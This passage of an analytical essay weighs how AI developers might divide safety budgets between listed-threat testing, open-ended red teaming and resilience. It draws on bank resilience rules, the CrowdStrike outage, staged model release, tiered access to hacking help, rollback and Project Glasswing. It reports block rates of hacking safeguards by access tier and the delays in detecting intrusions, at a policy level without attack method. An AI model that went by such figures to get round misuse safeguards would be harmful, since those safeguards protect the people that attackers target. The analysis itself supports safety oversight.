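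Irreversible harm is hard to represent in an average. The model treats a 1% chance of 4,000 units of harm as equal to a certain loss of 40, although a society could recover from many losses of 40 and might not recover from one of 4,000. A developer could give irreversible harm extra weight. Doubling the weight on harm from unlisted failures alone would raise the open-ended share to about 62%. But some of the most irreversible dangers, such as engineered pandemics, are already on the lists. Doubling the weight on harm from both listed and unlisted failures would leave the best split unchanged but strengthen the case for a larger total budget.

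Irreversible harm can also make resilience less valuable, since part of resilience is recovering afterwards. In the invented case, resilience deserves some effort only if it can affect more than about 71% of the remaining harm. If it could affect only half, the best split would be 47, 53 and 0, with nothing for resilience. Measures that stop an accident from growing would still help, because they act before the harm becomes permanent.

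### The case for a fixed minimum share

The rates are the biggest gap in the evidence, since nobody has compared listed testing with open-ended red teaming at equal cost. The invented case suggests that spending everything on the list while waiting for better evidence is a poor choice. The table shows the remaining harm for several fixed shares of the budget, depending on how well open-ended red teaming works.

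| Share for open-ended red teaming | It finds nothing | Rate of 0.005 | Rate of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.4 | 40.4 | 40.4 |
| 20% | 41.1 | 37.3 | 27.9 |
| 40% | 43.0 | 35.7 | 21.0 |
| 60% | 48.1 | 37.8 | 20.2 |
| 80% | 62.1 | 48.9 | 30.1 |

Spending 20% of the budget on the search for unlisted failures raises the remaining harm by 0.7 if the search is useless and lowers it by 12.5 if the search works at the higher rate. Not knowing the exact rate adds little harm once some effort goes to each activity. A developer who thought 0.005 and 0.02 equally likely would do best to spend about 49% on the search, and would expect to leave only 0.2 more harm than one who knew the true rate.

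Reserving 20 units for unlisted failures does little damage in this example because the last 20 units of listed testing barely reduce harm. If listed testing worked at a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.05, giving up those units would add 4.9 to the harm from listed failures, and a minimum share would be harder to justify. A minimum share could also be a mistake, though probably a small one, for a developer with a tiny budget. With 26 units and the original rates, reserving 20% would leave total harm at 57.3 instead of 56.4.

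A minimum share for open-ended red teaming also produces evidence of how productive it is. A developer that does none could go on treating the lack of discoveries as a reason not to search. Li and colleagues include a similar minimum in their statistical method, which lets testers concentrate on tasks they find interesting but requires them to draw a fixed fraction from real use. If that fraction is one-fifth, a failure in a neglected kind of task is weighted up to five times as heavily as usual. Without the minimum, reweighting could not make up for tasks that the testers never tried.

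A team could meet a minimum measured only in hours by running the same search again, so the developer would also need to record how many new kinds of failure each block of effort finds, how severe they are and how much checking they required. Lee, Tantithamthavorn and Böhme describe a policy of stopping a fuzzer when discoveries fall below a set rate, such as ten new branches of code in 15 minutes. For AI, a low rate of discovery could mean that few failures remain or that the testers have run out of ideas. Before cutting the search, the developer should therefore give some of the hours to different people, a different auditor model or a new source of prompts, and see whether the rate recovers.

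## Resilience: evidence on spending that does not depend on naming the threat

Some failures will get past a developer however well it searches. Spending money on limiting and repairing the damage could therefore do more good than running another test, and it can help even if nobody predicted the failure.

### Anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky makes the classic argument for spending that does not depend on naming the threat. He contrasts anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them, with resilience, which he defines as "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest" (quoted in Hidden Cove's essay *Carrying the Fire*).

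Anticipation works when people can predict a danger and know how to prevent it. Otherwise, they may spend heavily guarding against events that never happen and have less left for the ones that do. General resources such as money, skills and spare capacity keep their value either way. For example, a drug industry that can develop vaccines quickly is useful against many viruses, while a stockpile of one vaccine is useful only if its target virus spreads. Wildavsky also valued small accidents as a source of knowledge and thought modern societies had put too much into anticipation.

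The main objection is that people learn only from failures they survive. If each new kind of failure had a 1% chance of doing irreparable damage, a society would have only about a 60% chance of getting through 50 of them, even if it recovered fully from all repairable damage. Wildavsky accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but that exception could cover much of what worries AI developers, including engineered pandemics.

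Wildavsky's argument is also weaker where people foresaw a danger and ignored it. By 2007, banks could predict claims over payment protection insurance and knew they could prevent new ones by ending the sales practices that led to them. By Wildavsky's test, they should have relied on anticipation.

### Resilience rules for banks

Bank regulators first made banks hold capital against operational losses and later added rules about keeping services running. The Basel Committee's *Principles for operational resilience* (2021) are meant to help banks withstand events such as pandemics, cyber incidents, technology failures and natural disasters. Under these principles, banks should assume that disruptions will occur and decide, for each critical operation, how much disruption they will accept "from any type of operational risk".

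The UK has similar binding rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, requires many of them to set an impact tolerance for each important business service. This is "the maximum tolerable disruption" (FCA, quoted in Tech Monitor), expressed as a length of time (Morgan Lewis, 2024). The rules took effect on 31 March 2022, and firms had three years from then to finish mapping and testing their services and to make the necessary investments (Lewis Silkin, 2024).

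An invented bank could set and test a tolerance like this:

1. The bank lists the services whose failure could seriously harm customers or markets, and starts with outgoing payments.
2. Staff work out how long customers could manage without them. After about half a day, wages would arrive late and house purchases would start to fall through, so the board sets a limit of 12 hours.
3. Staff map what the service needs: 600 servers, a data centre with a backup, a payments team, and security software from an outside supplier.
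4. They test the service by taking these things away. If the main data centre fails, the backup takes over in three hours and staff clear the delayed payments in another four, which makes seven. If a faulty update crashes all 600 servers, 20 engineers who need half an hour for each server take 15 hours. With the four hours for delayed payments, that makes 19, and the bank fails the test.
5. The bank decides to install updates on a third of its servers first. At most 200 would then crash before anyone noticed, and the service would be back to normal in nine hours.

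The 12-hour limit doesn't depend on the cause of the disruption. The tests depend somewhat on the cause, because the rules refer to "severe but plausible" scenarios and somebody has to decide what is plausible. But a bank has far fewer resources than ways to lose them, so one test of what happens when every server crashes covers a bad update, a power surge and many kinds of attack. The method still misses harm that a bank does while its services are running normally, such as mis-selling.

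The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, is narrower because it covers only technology. Financial firms must manage technology risks, report major incidents, test their systems and control their dependence on suppliers. European supervisors can directly oversee critical suppliers, such as large cloud companies. One part of the law is closer to testing against listed threats than to resilience. It requires financial firms selected by supervisors to undergo a "threat-led" test, usually every three years, in which hired hackers imitate the methods of real attackers.

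### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A bank whose threat list focused on cyberattacks could easily have missed this danger, because the software that failed was there to stop cyberattacks.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but this did not fix computers that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at $500 million.

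British financial firms came through the CrowdStrike outage fairly well. The FCA saw "minimal consumer harm" and found no sector worse affected than the others, according to SC Media UK. Firms that had mapped their important services could restore the key ones first, according to the FCA, quoted in Computing's *UK financial firms urged to bolster resilience against future tech outages*. Firms also coped better if they had clear contracts, communication plans and detailed maps of their suppliers, according to FStech's *FCA tells financial firms to increase operational resilience after CrowdStrike chaos*.

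This is only weak evidence for the rules. The FCA was judging its own policy, and well-run firms may have finished the mapping early and also recovered quickly for other reasons. The outage came eight months before the deadline, when only some firms had done the work. Comparing the hours lost by firms that had and hadn't done it would give much better evidence than the regulator's impression.

Link, which runs the UK's cash machine network, told FStech that withdrawals jumped that morning. Cash is a good example of a general backup because people can use it when cards fail for any reason, although cash machines need computers too.

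The FCA's *CrowdStrike outage* identifies third-party problems as the leading cause of the incidents firms reported in 2022 and 2023. A bank that relies on an AI model can plan for losing it as it would plan for losing any other supplier's service, without knowing why the model might fail.

### Capital and backup systems

Capital is the most general kind of resilience, because a bank can in principle use it against any loss. Sands and colleagues argue that banks mostly can't use it in practice, because they have to keep their equity above a required share of their risk-weighted assets. They estimate that the 30 most important global banks held $411 billion of equity against operational risk, which they call "dead" capital for this reason.

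In a simplified example, a bank has $10 of equity and $100 of risk-weighted assets, $15 of which represent operational risk. Its capital ratio is 10%. If it loses $1 through an operational failure, its remaining $9 of equity can support only $90 of risk-weighted assets at that ratio. The bank has no quick way to reduce the $15, so it has to cut $10 of lending and trading. The cut is larger if the capital formula counts past losses. Borrowers therefore suffer from the bank's mistake, although one purpose of the capital was to protect them.

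Sands and colleagues would put the capital for operational risk in a separate buffer. In the same example, the bank would have $1.50 in the buffer and $8.50 of equity against $85 of lending and trading assets, which is still 10%. After the $1 loss, it would have 50 cents left in the buffer and wouldn't need to cut lending. The bank would need the regulator's permission to use the money, and would have to agree on repairs and a plan to refill the buffer. The regulator would set part of the buffer by judgement, so it could demand more from a bank that had sold the same product as a recently penalised competitor.

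Sands and colleagues concede that banks pay for most large operational losses out of profits, so the bank in the example might not have to cut lending. They reply that the operational-risk capital then serves no purpose while the bank stays in business. It would still help creditors if the bank failed, though operational losses rarely cause a bank to fail on their own. A bigger doubt is that banks might not use the new buffer. During the 2020 pandemic, supervisors encouraged banks to draw on other buffers, but many were reluctant, partly because they feared how investors would react.

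Karen Petrou, co-founder of the consultancy FedFin, would rather banks spent money on backup systems than held it as capital against operational failures. She compares many of these failures to a power cut, when a generator helps a household more than savings to replace spoiled groceries. A bank can't turn capital into a working payment system fast enough to prevent damage, and money held as capital can't be spent on backups. She also criticises an American capital proposal for giving banks no credit for insurance.

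The comparison works for outages but not for legal claims. Fines, settlements and compensation made up about three-quarters of banks' largest losses, and no backup system would have reduced them. Petrou recommends preventing those losses through better governance. A bank needs both capital and backup systems, since capital can pay a penalty but can't restart a computer. Loss records tend to understate the value of backup systems because they omit most of the harm that outages cause customers.

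### Resilience inside an AI developer

Staged release limits how many people a failure can reach. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to about 50 organisations in April 2026. In June it added about 150 more in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic held back wider release until there were stronger safeguards against misuse, which it believed no developer had yet built. A small first group can in principle notice any kind of fault, but these organisations were using the model to look for security flaws, so they were unlikely to find out, for example, how it responds to a distressed teenager.

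Anthropic lets vetted security professionals apply for different levels of access to hacking abilities, and it measured the effect of these limits by testing Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks. The safeguards blocked every task on the first prompt for users outside the programme, 46 at the level meant for defensive work, and none at the level for authorised attackers. At that last level the model completed 34 tasks, as many as with no safeguards, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The effect is large, but hacking is a named threat, and protection at the level for authorised attackers depends on how well Anthropic vets people.

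Monitoring and incident response are more general. In recent incidents, noticing the problem was usually the slow part. The UK's AI Security Institute took three days to notice that its July test had gone wrong but only about an hour to contain it, and Anthropic's earliest intrusion went unnoticed for at least six months. Judging by this small sample, developers would gain more from faster detection than from faster rollback (replacing a faulty model with an earlier one).

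Rollback works best when a model runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can then replace it for every customer at once. The developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and restoring an older model does not retrieve data that an agent has taken. Similarly, CrowdStrike's quick withdrawal of its faulty update did not repair the computers that had already crashed.

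Rollback can also cause harm if hospitals or banks depend on the model. If customers can manage without the model for 12 hours, the developer can switch it off on suspicion and investigate, but otherwise the developer will be tempted to wait for proof. Customers' impact tolerances could therefore make developers quicker to act.

Securing a model's weights protects against many kinds of misuse, since a thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for anything. It doesn't help if the developer's own copy misbehaves. Researchers at RAND described five levels of weight security in 2024, but there seems to be no published estimate of how many thefts such measures have prevented.

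### Money for resilience in society

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, runs a programme on what it calls AI resilience. The programme's head, Zaremba, announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* in mid-2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The foundation expects to invest $25 billion in the coming years, but that figure also covers medical research. The foundation's home page, which had news up to 21 September, named no recipients of resilience grants, and its latest link about the programme was still Zaremba's launch essay. The foundation may have paid grants without announcing them there.

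The programme covers four named dangers: biological threats, cyberattacks, unsafe AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Much of the work on models and young people would be evaluation and research, which help people anticipate harm more than recover from it. The biological work is the most general, because Zaremba favours "pathogen-agnostic" measures, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, that would work against many airborne diseases, including natural ones.

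America's emergency medical stockpile shows the value of that approach. For much of the 2010s nearly half its budget went to anthrax vaccine, The New York Times reported in 2021, and officials did not fully replace the masks they had handed out in the 2009 flu pandemic. When Covid-19 arrived, masks ran short and the anthrax vaccine was no use. Officials could have bought masks without predicting which virus would spread. If terrorists had released anthrax instead, buying the vaccine would have looked wiser.

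Public budgets are much larger than the foundation's grants so far. For 2024, Congress gave the stockpile about $1 billion and the national cyber defence agency almost $3 billion.

OpenAI itself has promised more for cyber defence. In September 2026 it committed $1 billion to subsidised access to its security models, plus training and technical support, for organisations that run essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that American organisations come first. Part of the commitment is a discount on OpenAI's own products, so it could cost the company well below $1 billion. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a smaller scheme that gives vetted users access to a biology model for work on biodefence and pandemic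 preparedness.

Liability and insurance pay for harm after it happens, whatever its cause. The EU's new product liability rules, which treat software as a product, will apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability gives it little extra reason to prevent harm far above that amount. In late 2025, some large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. Insurers avoid risks they can't price, so cover may be hardest to buy for unforeseen failures.

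### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026, has produced more measurable results than the other AI programmes. It gives organisations that maintain important software access to Mythos models so they can find and fix flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It also gave $2.5 million in cash to two open-source security groups and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

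Finding flaws was much easier than fixing them. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said in May that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Several maintainers were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that the small number of patches looked odd and that Anthropic was withholding the details that would explain it. Anthropic said the number was low because many reports were recent, maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, and there were too few people to do the work.

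The gap remained in November, when Anthropic had recorded 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The fixes amount to 0.6% of all findings, or 4% of the 5,276 that remain in Anthropic's public register after excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, looked at 34 of the reports he had received and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

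These counts leave out much of the programme. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part, not what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own software. Anthropic says partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, but that figure comes from a survey, and the flaws may not all have been fixed.

Companies can fix their own code quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and customers of another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. Open-source projects mostly lack people to check reports and write fixes. Usage credits will help them only as far as AI models can do that work.

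Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck traces to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been minor, or defenders may have fixed the important ones in time. Banks' low losses from cyberattacks are ambiguous in the same way.

### How general each measure is

Each patch fixes one flaw in one program, so someone has to find that flaw first. Anthropic also recommends older precautions, such as secure default settings, multi-factor authentication and full activity logs, which help no matter which flaw an attacker uses. Protective measures vary in how general they are, and the table lists them roughly from most to least general.

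| Measure | What people must identify beforehand | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Usable capital | Nothing, apart from how much to hold | Harm that money can't repair |
| Rollback | Nothing, but somebody must notice the fault | Downloaded models and harm already done |
| Impact tolerance | The service to protect | Harm done while the service is running |
| Network monitoring | What normal traffic looks like | Harm that happens in conversation |
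| Securing weights | Theft | Failures of the developer's own copy |
| Masks and air cleaning | Airborne disease | Other routes of infection and all non-biological harm |
| Limits on hacking help | Cyberattack | Other misuse |
| Patching | A particular flaw | Every other flaw |

Most of the money AI companies have announced is for the lower half of the table, so a developer could spend a billion dollars on "resilience" and still be poorly prepared for a danger that isn't on its threat list.

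### Resilience as an excuse for less testing

A developer might also point to its resilience spending to justify weaker tests. There is no clear case of this so far, but developers have an incentive to do it, since a bad test result can delay a release and a grant for cyber defence brings good publicity without that risk. OpenAI announced its $1 billion pledge while it was under scrutiny for the attack on Hugging Face. The timing doesn't show that the pledge replaced other safety work, and OpenAI had also strengthened its monitoring after the attack.

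The work of checking can also move from the developer to other people. Poireault reports that by October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software and checked only about 6,000 by hand. It then released a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for every finding. The maintainers chose this, but they now do checking that Anthropic would otherwise have had to pay for.

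Moving some effort from testing to resilience can be sensible. In the worked budget it lowered total harm slightly, though that result depends on an invented figure for how well resilience works. A developer that wants to test less because it can recover quickly should first have to show that it can, for instance by planting a harmless fault in a live system and timing how long its staff take to notice it and switch back to an older model. No such drill could justify weaker tests for engineered pathogens, because switching off a model does not stop an outbreak it has already helped to start.
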